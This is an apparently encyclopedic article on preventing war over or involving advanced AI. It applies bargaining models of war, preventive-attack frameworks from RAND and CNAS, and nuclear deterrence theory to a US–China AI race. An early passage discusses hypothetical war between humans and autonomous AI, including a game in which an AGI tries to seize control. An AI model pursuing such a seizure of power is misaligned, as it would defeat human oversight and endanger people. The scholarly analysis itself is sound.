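# Preventing and deterring war involving advanced AI

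## What wars could involve advanced AI, and why do rivals ever fight?

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Countries could fight a war over it or with it, or the AI could itself be one of the sides. No such war has happened. Most of the theory on how to prevent one is older than the technology. It comes from the study of nuclear rivalry during the Cold War and from a partly mathematical literature on why governments sometimes fight even when they stand to lose a great deal.

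"Advanced AI" covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several American companies openly aim to build such systems (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047 (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Forecasts have since moved earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

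### Three kinds of conflict

States might fight over AI development itself. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the approach of AGI could lead states to start wars, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. The obvious targets would be data centres, chip factories and anything else a lead in AI depends on. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

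Private companies build most advanced AI, but this section discusses states because governments can buy what companies make, and foreign governments may not distinguish a company from its home state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

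In a conflict over AI development, the leading state wants to deter the laggard from attacking its laboratories and data centres while there is still time. The laggard wants to deter the leader from using its head start to dominate everyone else. These aims clash because the laggard's most natural threat is to attack the leader's data centres, which is what the leader is trying to prevent.

A war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a dispute over a border or an island, can still involve AI because the armies use it. The aim is still to deter a would-be aggressor from an invasion or missile strike, but AI changes the likely outcome of the fighting, its speed, and how much each side knows about the other. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and RAND colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US military look for uses of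 AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command" (leaving junior commanders to decide how to carry out an order). Rendall and colleagues worry more about speed, because automated forces leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which may push some leaders to automate nuclear launch decisions as well.

The remaining possibility is a war between humans and AI systems that act for themselves. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein, considers only systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate and plan around other agents' decisions, and have roughly human-level power. It leaves out weak systems because they pose little danger, and vastly stronger ones because strategic analysis would no longer apply, just as it doesn't apply to people and the anthills they step on. Goldstein uses "war" broadly, for any large-scale,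 violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal, so the AI side needs neither a state nor an army. It could be a single system, a swarm of copies, or an insurgency inside a weak country.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a possible conflict between an AGI and human authorities as a simple game. The AGI either stays peaceful or tries to seize control, and the authorities either trust it or try to shut it down preemptively. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both stable in this game, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. So people need to deter an AI from seizing power, and something also has to deter people from attacking an AI that would have left them alone. It is also unclear whether an AI can take part in deterrence the way a government can, since it may have no cities or population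 to lose.

The categories overlap. A war over data centres would be fought partly with AI, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a hurried race to build AI makes humans more likely to lose control of it.

### The deal that war destroys

Every side in a war loses something, including the winner. So why don't the two sides estimate how the war would end and settle on roughly those terms without fighting? *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this question to test explanations of war. A good explanation has to show why the sides could not find an outcome they both preferred to war. Showing that fighting looked attractive to somebody isn't enough. By that standard, "there is no world government to stop them" and "the two were rivals" explain very little.

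The bargaining model of war builds on this idea. Suppose that A and B dispute something divisible with a total value of 1. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a version in which A wins a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share d of the prize whoever wins. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B on average.

A will accept any peaceful share above p(1 − d). B will let A have at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), because B would do better by fighting than by giving up more. The shares between those limits make up the bargaining range. The upper limit equals p(1 − d) + d, so the width of the range is d, the fraction that war would destroy.

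Take an even contest, p = 0.5, in which war destroys a fifth of the prize, d = 0.2. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. A accepts anything above 0.4, B concedes anything up to 0.6, and every division in between beats war for both. Fearon's own example has the same structure with different numbers. Two players divide $100, and each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them, so the range runs from $30 to $70. (It comes out wider because each player pays a separate $20, and the costs add up to 40% of the prize.)

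If A is much stronger, with p = 0.8, the range moves to between 0.64 and 0.84 but is still 0.2 wide. An unequal balance of power changes how much each side gets, but by itself it doesn't give either side a reason to fight.

When the existing division falls outside the range, one state is what Powell calls dissatisfied, meaning that it prefers war to what it already has. If A holds 0.35 in the even contest, it is dissatisfied, because war is worth 0.4. B can fix this by conceding another 0.05, which leaves B with 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it could expect from war. When both sides know all the numbers, B always does better by making the concession, however large it has to be, because B keeps everything that the war would have destroyed.

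The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy the risk of losing everything (Fearon allows that Hitler may have) and that the sides can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. The second assumption looks shaky for a war over AI development, because at most one state can dominate. Fearon argues that, in general, side payments or taking turns can usually substitute for dividing an indivisible prize. Powell goes further, arguing that even when the prize really can't be split, a lottery that gives each side its fair odds of winning would spare both sides the losses of a war with the same odds. States don't hold such a lottery because nobody can make the loser respect the result, so on this view the underlying problem is trust.

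### When the sides disagree about who would win

So far A and B have shared one estimate of p. Let them differ. A puts its own chance of victory at p_A, and B puts A's chance at p_B. A now demands at least p_A(1 − d), while B offers at most p_B(1 − d) + d. No deal satisfies both once

p_A − p_B > d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.25. If A puts its chances of winning at 0.6 and B puts A's chances at 0.4, A wants at least 0.48 and B will concede up to 0.52, which leaves a narrow range for a deal. If A's estimate rises to 0.7, A wants at least 0.56 and no deal is possible. Only optimism narrows the range, which widens if each side thinks the other is more likely to win.

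The cost of war therefore decides how much optimism peace can survive:

| Share destroyed (d) | Range when both put p at 0.5 | Disagreement that rules out a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 to 0.525 | more than about 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | none can |

If AI made some form of war, such as a campaign of cyberattacks, seem likely to bring only small losses, even a small disagreement about the outcome could rule out a settlement. If both sides expect a war to destroy half of what they are fighting over, a deal is still possible even when each is certain it would win.

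Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so they can rationally disagree only if one has private information, meaning something the other doesn't know. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it also knew how much its own army had improved.

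Japan could not simply explain this to Russia. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and telling them how Japan planned to win would have helped them stop it. Each side in a dispute wants to avoid war, but each also wants good terms, which gives it a motive to exaggerate its strength or resolve. Each side knows the other has this motive, so it gives little weight to what the other says. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning changed few minds in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

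A state can convince a rival of its resolve by doing something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army. Unfortunately, the actions that distinguish resolute states from bluffers tend to carry a real risk of war.

Private information is a greater obstacle to peace when it concerns a state's military strength than when it concerns its costs or resolve, according to *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature (Baliga and Sjöström 2024). When only the costs are secret, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to strength, and every state, whatever its costs, prefers that to war. When strength is secret, a strong state will settle only for a large share, and a weak state can ask for the same share by pretending to be strong. To discourage this pretence, any bargaining procedure has to attach some risk of war to the larger claim, so none can guarantee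 peace.

AI capabilities seem to be among those that are harder for rivals to assess. Rendall and colleagues observe that analysts cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that the available measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Some of the resulting disagreement would be honest error about an unfamiliar technology, which Fearon would attribute to the limits of human reasoning rather than to rational secrecy. Better measurement should reduce honest error, but it does less about secrecy, because a state that gains from being misjudged has no interest in an accurate test.

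### When neither side can trust the deal

Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. If wars happen because the two sides lack information about each other, they should end once the sides learn it, yet civil wars continue for years after both sides know each other well. Britain's decision in 1939 is even harder to explain this way, because the more the government learned about Hitler's aims, the surer it became that it would rather fight than satisfy them.

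The other main explanation is the commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. This can happen even without secrets or misjudgement. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to do so.

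The same model covers the gunslingers' problem, which is the advantage of shooting first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does. With d = 0.2, A will keep the peace only if it has at least 0.52, and B will keep it only if A has at most 0.48. No division satisfies both, even though they agree on every number. In general, no division is safe if the difference between A's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second exceeds d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 here.

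A pre-emptive attack is one made because the enemy seems about to strike. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, so neither has this motive. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a few aggressive states can be enough to destroy it. Nearly every state prefers peace, but these few would attack regardless. The most nervous of the peaceful states attack because they fear facing an aggressor. That gives slightly less nervous states a reason to attack too, and the same reasoning then spreads to calmer and calmer states. Under some assumptions, war becomes certain even though the share of real aggressors is close to zero.

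Historians often cite 1914 as the model case of a war caused by first-strike advantage, with each power afraid that waiting would let the enemy land a decisive blow. Fearon doubts this, because the same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons for years, and worries about striking first came late in the crisis. He thinks a first-strike advantage seldom causes a war by itself. More often it narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, which leaves less room for bluffs and mistakes.

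A preventive war is an attack made now because the attacker expects the enemy to be stronger later, whether or not the enemy plans to attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, which would have changed the balance of power between them. The commitment problem here comes from a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning. The rising state would gladly promise to stay moderate, but it will have every reason to renegotiate once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

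Concessions can also cause the power shift. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the territory gained an advantage in the next dispute. Advanced AI looks like an extreme case, since a state that made concessions on chips or computing power would lose some of its ability to resist the next demand.

### What it takes to deter an attack

Deterrence works by influencing a potential attacker's decision. Schaub (2009), in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, describes the attacker as comparing the value of complying with the value of defying. Deterrence by denial reduces the value of defying by making an attack unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation without changing the attack's chance of success.

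The bargaining model can represent both denial and punishment. In the earlier example, dissatisfied A holds 0.35 and values war at 0.4. If B refuses to make any concession, it could use denial, strengthening its defences until A's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to below about 0.44. It could also use punishment, arranging for a war to destroy 30% of the prize instead of 20%. Either way, war would no longer be worth more to A than what it already has. A drawback of punishment is that the extra destruction usually falls on B as well.

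A threat deters only if the other side understands which act would trigger a response and roughly what that response would be. A secret capability deters nobody until its owner reveals it, and revealing some capabilities, such as knowledge of a hidden flaw in an enemy's computer network, makes them useless. The side making the threat also needs the means and the will to carry it out. For threats of punishment, will is the harder requirement, because retaliating after an attack brings the victim further losses and may restore nothing. Threats of denial require less will, since a state under attack will generally defend itself anyway.

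The last condition is that the party that holds back must expect to be spared. If A thinks that B will destroy it whether or not it attacks, B's threats won't deter A, however large and believable they are, because A gains nothing by complying. Patell and Guest apply this to American AI policy. A rival that expected the United States to use AI against its survival might attack despite the danger, so the United States has its own reasons to convince rivals that it will show restraint.

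Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions about as well as anything has. Its foundation is the secure second strike: nuclear forces able to retaliate even after the enemy has struck first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a compact formula for what it does. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the victim, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. A first strike is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

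V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If we ignore I, the prize has to be worth only a ninth of the retaliatory damage to justify a first strike that succeeds nine times in ten, but nine times the damage to justify one that succeeds one time in ten. As π, the probability of success, approaches zero, no prize is large enough, and waiting is safe for both sides.

The same paper argues that a race to AGI has no counterpart to the second strike, because the winner would dominate in every domain and leave the loser nothing to retaliate with. This assumes that AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one actor could get its way against all others and keep that position, which other authors dispute. Patell and Guest are cautious about whether this is possible, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could tolerate, and many demanding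 technical conditions would have to hold at once. But they add that a rival may act out of fear of such an advantage long before anyone knows whether it is technically achievable, and may accept a risk of nuclear war if it believes its survival is at stake.

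## When does one state's lead in AI tempt a rival to attack?

A state that expects to grow weaker has to compare fighting now with the terms it will have to accept later. Adding a second period to the bargaining model makes this comparison exact. In each period, a weakening state D and a strengthening state R divide a prize worth 1. D would win a war in the first period with probability p1, and a war in the second with a lower probability p2. If D attacks in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both periods, but the fighting destroys a share d of each period's prize.

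Attacking is therefore worth 2·p1(1 − d) to D. If D waits, the most R can give it in the first period is the whole prize, which is 1. By the second period R is stronger and has no reason to concede more than D could then expect from fighting, which is p2(1 − d). So D attacks if

2·p1(1 − d) > 1 + p2(1 − d).

Suppose D has an 80% chance of winning a war today (p1 = 0.8), and war destroys a tenth of the prize (d = 0.1). Attacking is then worth 1.44 to D. If D's chance of winning later (p2) will fall to 0.3, even the most generous peace is worth only 1.27, so D attacks. If it will fall only to 0.6, peace can be worth as much as 1.54, so R can offer D enough to prevent an attack. D attacks if p2 is below about 0.49.

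When D attacks, the war is wasteful for both sides. R expects only 0.36 from it, so R would rather give D 1.5 of the total of 2 and keep 0.5. But R can hand over at most 1 in the first period. It would have to promise the other 0.5 for the second, when D will be too weak to extract more than 0.27. D foresees this, so it doesn't believe the promise.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that both states know all the numbers, care equally about the two periods and are not averse to risk. D will certainly decline unless it fights. R cannot slow its own rise or commit to a later payment, and once it is ahead it demands as much as D would accept rather than fight. The model also treats war as a single event that settles everything, which does not fit attacks such as a cyberattack on a data centre.

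### The RAND framework

Burdette and Demelash, writing for the American research organisation RAND, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the available preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (final version of the paper, quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*).

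A fast shift in power can lead to war when a slower shift of the same size would not. Suppose the model has a third period, D's chance of winning starts at 0.7, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Attacking at once is worth 3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.68 to D. If D's chance drops to 0.3 in the second period and stays there, waiting brings at most 1 now and 0.48 over the remaining two periods, so D attacks. If its chance falls to 0.5 in the second period and 0.3 in the third, the remaining two periods are worth 0.8, so waiting can bring 1.8 and D does not attack. D has no reason to attack in the second period either. The slower decline lets R spread its concessions over more than one period while D is still strong enough to demand them.

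Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applies this to how AI spreads. If economies and armies are slow to adopt even very capable systems, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. The danger grows if AI systems start building better AI systems and the military balance changes very quickly as a result.

The duration of a lead matters because a lasting advantage makes the future count for more than the present. Suppose the second period is worth w times as much as the first, d is again 0.1, and the weaker state has a 0.4 chance of winning now and 0.1 later. If the periods count equally, this state stays at peace, since attacking is worth 0.72 and waiting can bring up to 1.09. Once w passes about 2.4, it attacks. So a laggard that expects to copy the leader's advances fairly soon has little reason to fight, while one that expects permanent subordination may risk a war it will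 probably lose.

An attack also has to stop the attacker's decline, or at least delay it long enough to matter. How well force would work depends on where AI progress comes from. If it comes mainly from ever larger computing clusters, a few huge data centres make tempting targets, and Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing, hardening and duplicating them. If it comes mainly from ideas and software, an attacker could destroy the data centres and still leave most of the rival's knowledge intact.

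The worst potential consequence of an attack is a general war. Burdette and Demelash think that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believe both that AGI will leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that they can prevent this by force without setting off a war that would destroy them anyway. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because leaders must see the rival as dangerous enough to justify an attack but unlikely to hit back very hard.

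Decline is dangerous only if the stronger state exploits it, so the declining state's expectations about its rival matter too. Burdette and Demelash use "conflict" to mean excessive demands backed by new strength as well as armed attack. In the earlier example, where D's chances fall from 0.8 to 0.3, R might turn out to be moderate and leave D in the second period with the 0.72 that its present strength would earn. Given that possibility, D attacks only if it puts the chance of exploitation above about 62%. Reassurance therefore doesn't have to be perfect to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest argue that American commitments to restraint would be most useful where rivals are worried but unsure, because they could keep the worry below the level that leads to war.

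### A low risk that depends on beliefs

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They had reached both conclusions in an earlier version, a working paper of May 2025.

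The two-period model suggests one reason the leader may be more tempted to attack, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. With d = 0.1 and two equally important periods, no state attacks unless its present chance of winning is above about 0.56, however far that chance is about to fall. A laggard's chance will often be lower than this. A state that alone had AGI would easily exceed the threshold, and it would also have an advantage to lose as others caught up. The laggard attacks only if it expects the leader's advantage to last, as in the example with w.

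According to Burdette and Demelash, a change in leaders' beliefs would raise the odds of war most. Those beliefs could cause a war even if they were false. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover to keep its lead.

There is a little evidence that such beliefs shape recommendations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal processes. A more aggressive response isn't necessarily a military one, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences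 of their advice. Still, their advice depended on what they thought AGI was and how much time they thought was left, roughly as one would expect from the RAND framework.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that powerful AI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping quiet leaves leaders unprepared, and advisers then have to hope that the technology itself brings stability. Clark thinks the case for informing leaders is less conclusive than it first looks.

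### Iraq in 1981 and China in 1964

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 scores high on almost every variable in the framework. The Israeli government expected a nuclear-armed Iraq to threaten Israel's existence and regarded Saddam Hussein as an enemy who would use whatever power he acquired. The target was a single French-built reactor near Baghdad. It didn't yet contain nuclear fuel, so a raid would not spread radioactive material, which gave Israel a reason to attack before the fuel was loaded. Iraq was already fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

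The raid destroyed the reactor, but historians still argue over whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq pursue one more urgently. Iraq went on to build a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, and international inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered a similar attack on China. President Kennedy had his envoy sound out Moscow about joint or tacitly approved action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department planners then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little, and that an attack might miss important facilities. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb the following month. It used uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected,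 so the doubts about finding the right targets were well founded.

The cases differ most clearly in the expected power shift. The United States had an enormous nuclear lead in 1964, and a few Chinese bombs would barely have reduced it. In the model's terms, p2 was close to p1. Israel, a small country with a few large cities, thought that even one or two Iraqi bombs could be fatal. China was the harder target, but American officials didn't have to settle whether a strike would work, because most did not think the danger justified one. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the emphasis on beliefs.

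Like Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, an AI data centre is large, expensive and easy to find. But the country attacked would probably have other data centres, and its engineers would survive a night-time raid. In the most important rivalry, both countries also have nuclear weapons.

### Reasons to doubt that anyone would strike

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. First, superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers, who have no experience of it, are likely to treat it as science fiction. Second, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could do so. Third, it is hard to imagine China or the United States, the leading AI powers, going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless from the outside.

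Replacing the model's all-or-nothing war with a limited strike shows how much the risk of nuclear war matters. If the strike works, D's chances stay at 0.8 instead of falling to 0.3, and its second period is worth 0.72 instead of 0.27. If it works half the time, the average gain is 0.225. If the strike might also set off a nuclear war, and D's loss from that war would be ten times the value of the prize, then any risk of nuclear war above about 2.3% makes striking worse for D than not striking. The multiple of ten is arbitrary, and a higher one would lower the threshold.

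The same calculation weakens the earlier explanation for why monopolists are more dangerous than laggards. The gain from a limited strike depends on how much of D's decline it prevents, not on whether D starts out stronger. A laggard that would lose a full-scale war could still benefit from wrecking a data centre, provided the victim didn't escalate.

Rendall and colleagues don't consider their doubts decisive. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Its disputed status could already lead to a war between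 China and the United States. A race for AI would make a crisis there harder to contain, so AI could be among the causes of a war that began over the island's status.

Of the three reasons for doubt, disbelief in superintelligence seems the least durable. It restrains leaders only while they find the idea far-fetched, and Rendall and colleagues note that the same complacency makes governments slow to prepare for losing control of AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises a similar concern about China. American security is unlikely to keep Chinese spies out, so China will probably be able to follow technical developments inside American projects. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Beijing might not change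 its mind until the shift in power looked both large and close.

It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest an all-out effort to get there first. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who attributes the claim that such a race exists almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. American policy has also been inconsistent, as Washington has allowed the sale of some advanced Nvidia chips to China under certain conditions. But if American leaders act as though a race is under way, China may conclude that it has to join.

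### Is the danger in not knowing, or in moving too fast?

Unlike the states in the two-period model, real governments have to guess how far the balance of power will shift. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether this uncertainty or the pace of change is the greater threat to peace.

Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives. Outsiders can't easily inspect the private code, data and computing clusters behind AI progress, so each government assumes the worst about what its rivals have. It builds up in response, which alarms the rivals in turn. Some leaders may decide it is safer to strike than to wait. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea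 and Cuba. She thinks getting through this period quickly could make the world safer, as long as other governments can follow the progress. AGI might then help by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement before anyone orders it.

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks that speed is the problem. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and states will face the same pressure. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years in which both sides worked out doctrines and procedures and learned to talk to each other. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel that it had to attack at once, even on incomplete information. (Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, though it is preventive war in the sense used here.)

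Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could shorten a long period of ambiguity. Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, hardly any of that period is left, and speeding up would mostly remove the time governments have to prepare.

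Kreps's case also depends on moderate transparency, with governments able to see things like test results and how much computing is used in training. She admits that a state may fear being the only one to disclose. The collection's editors think the dispute may depend on whether competition makes transparency less likely. It plausibly would, because a race gives each side more to hide.

Even real transparency would not always reassure a rival. In the original example, D attacks if its chances will fall to 0.3 and holds back if they will fall to 0.6. If D doesn't know which to expect, it attacks when it puts the probability of the steeper fall, q, above about 0.37. If q is 0.5, an uninformed D always attacks, so showing it the truth prevents a war half the time. If q is 0.3, an uninformed D never attacks, so showing it the truth causes a war 30% of the time. Information therefore helps most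 when leaders are already very afraid and their fear is exaggerated, but clear evidence could provoke an attack when leaders are complacent and the shift really is large.

Uncertainty may also give leaders a reason to delay, if they expect to learn more before the chance to strike disappears. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") allows that uncertainty about what AGI will bring could either make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest when leaders already expect the worst.

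### Does it help if the gap is small?

A small gap between the United States and China would in many circumstances be safer than a large one, because a follower close behind has less reason to fear that the leader will dominate it. But a gap can be small either because it was always small or because a leader with a huge advantage is losing it. The table uses the two-period model again, with d = 0.1 and periods of equal importance, to show what the leader would do as its advantage shrinks.

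| Leader's chance of winning now | Its chance later | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can bring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.45 | attack |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.45 | peace, barely |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.45 | peace |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.36 | peace |

In this model, a leader that starts at 0.9 attacks rather than accept equality, while one that starts at 0.6 lets its rival draw level and even overtake it. The leader's decision depends on how far its position will fall, and the moment of overtaking has no special importance. Overtaking does become dangerous if whoever is ahead afterwards will stay ahead. When the second period counts more than about 2.6 times as much as the first, a state that expects to fall from 0.6 to 0.4 also attacks.

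Brundage thinks the leading AI companies are far from able to stop sophisticated government hackers from stealing their models, so other states will by default stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. Rendall and colleagues mention the related view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Before anyone has AGI, this should calm a state that is behind, because it can expect to copy what it can't develop itself. But a state that already has AGI, and has gained a commanding military lead from it, would expect the same theft to end that lead. If it thought its rival would catch up in only a few months, it might want to use its advantage before then.

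Also, p1 and p2 measure only military power, and a gap in military power isn't the same as a gap in AI capability. A state could be a year ahead in AI and have little military advantage, or it could, at least in principle, turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage if progress were fast enough. The same lead could have very different military effects at different stages of development. So a figure for how many months China trails the United States, or how far freely downloadable models trail the best private ones, wouldn't settle how close either state is to attacking.

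### A plan for intervention, and China's reply

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is a study of how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. It starts from the premise that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the decisions each government would then face. It covers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it while the other doesn't, and both have it. These phases may blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight, which would make it hard for a government planning a preventive strike to tell whether it was too early to justify one or too late for one to work.

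CNAS is fairly cautious about how far AGI would shift power, since building it would not automatically give either country dominance. The country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Under the RAND framework, these points lower the pressure to attack.

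CNAS nonetheless recommends that American policymakers rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI programme, to work out when and how they might act. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft may be less dangerous than intervention, because a state that expects to copy its rival's AGI has less to fear from coming second. CNAS also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI more closely and opening diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI.

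Jacob Stokes, the study's lead author and a former White House official, presented it at an online event. He said there that agencies including the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures such as strikes on Chinese data centres. The study's published summary and recommendations don't mention military strikes.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the study "highly inflammatory" and likened talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It stressed that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that CNAS has close ties to official Washington, so such ideas could end up in policy. It also acknowledged that Stokes had warned of severe tensions and military escalation. The editorial gives some idea of how American contingency planning can sound in Beijing, though it isn't a formal statement by the Chinese government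 and may be aimed partly at domestic readers.

An exercise might well show American officials that a strike would achieve too little to be worth the risk, and it would be good for them to learn that before a crisis. But discussing strikes in public gives Chinese leaders evidence that conflict is coming whatever they do. It also gives them a reason to hide and harden their data centres and to treat AGI as a matter of national survival. By CNAS's own account, most of China's AI community doesn't yet see AGI that way.

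## Could advanced AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

A state that trails in AI has the most reason to fight if it expects the leader to conquer it or dictate terms to it later. If the trailing state has nuclear weapons, the leader could do either only after removing the danger of nuclear retaliation. If AI can remove that danger, the trailing state's fear of permanent subordination is reasonable. Otherwise, even an enormous lead in AI gives the leader little power over the trailing state's territory or survival, and the trailing state has much less reason to launch a preventive attack.

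James Fearon, whose 1995 article asked why states fight when both would gain from a settlement, expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI. In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he accepts that AI could transform weapons and economies, but he doesn't think it would let one state take large amounts of territory from another whose nuclear forces are well protected. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from current language models to superintelligence, because people have predicted a military revolution from all of them.

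### Wrestling matches and auctions

Before nuclear weapons, an invader usually had to defeat a country's army to be able to do the most harm to its population. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they removed this step. A country that has them can destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield.

He compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side tends to win. A confrontation between two nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run. The higher bidder wins, and this is often the side that cares more about the issue.

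His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons it would be almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it, but with them it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads but still hasn't been able to make the Kim regime give up its weapons programme.

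To illustrate the auction with invented numbers, suppose that each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, that Washington values overthrowing the regime at 2, and that Kim values staying in power at 50. Suppose also that each side expects the other to give way unless war breaks out first. A side that values the issue at V will then accept a risk of war r as long as (1 − r)V is greater than 100r, which means any r below V/(V + 100). Washington will therefore accept a risk of about 2% and Kim about 33%, and neither limit depends directly on the size of either side's army or economy.

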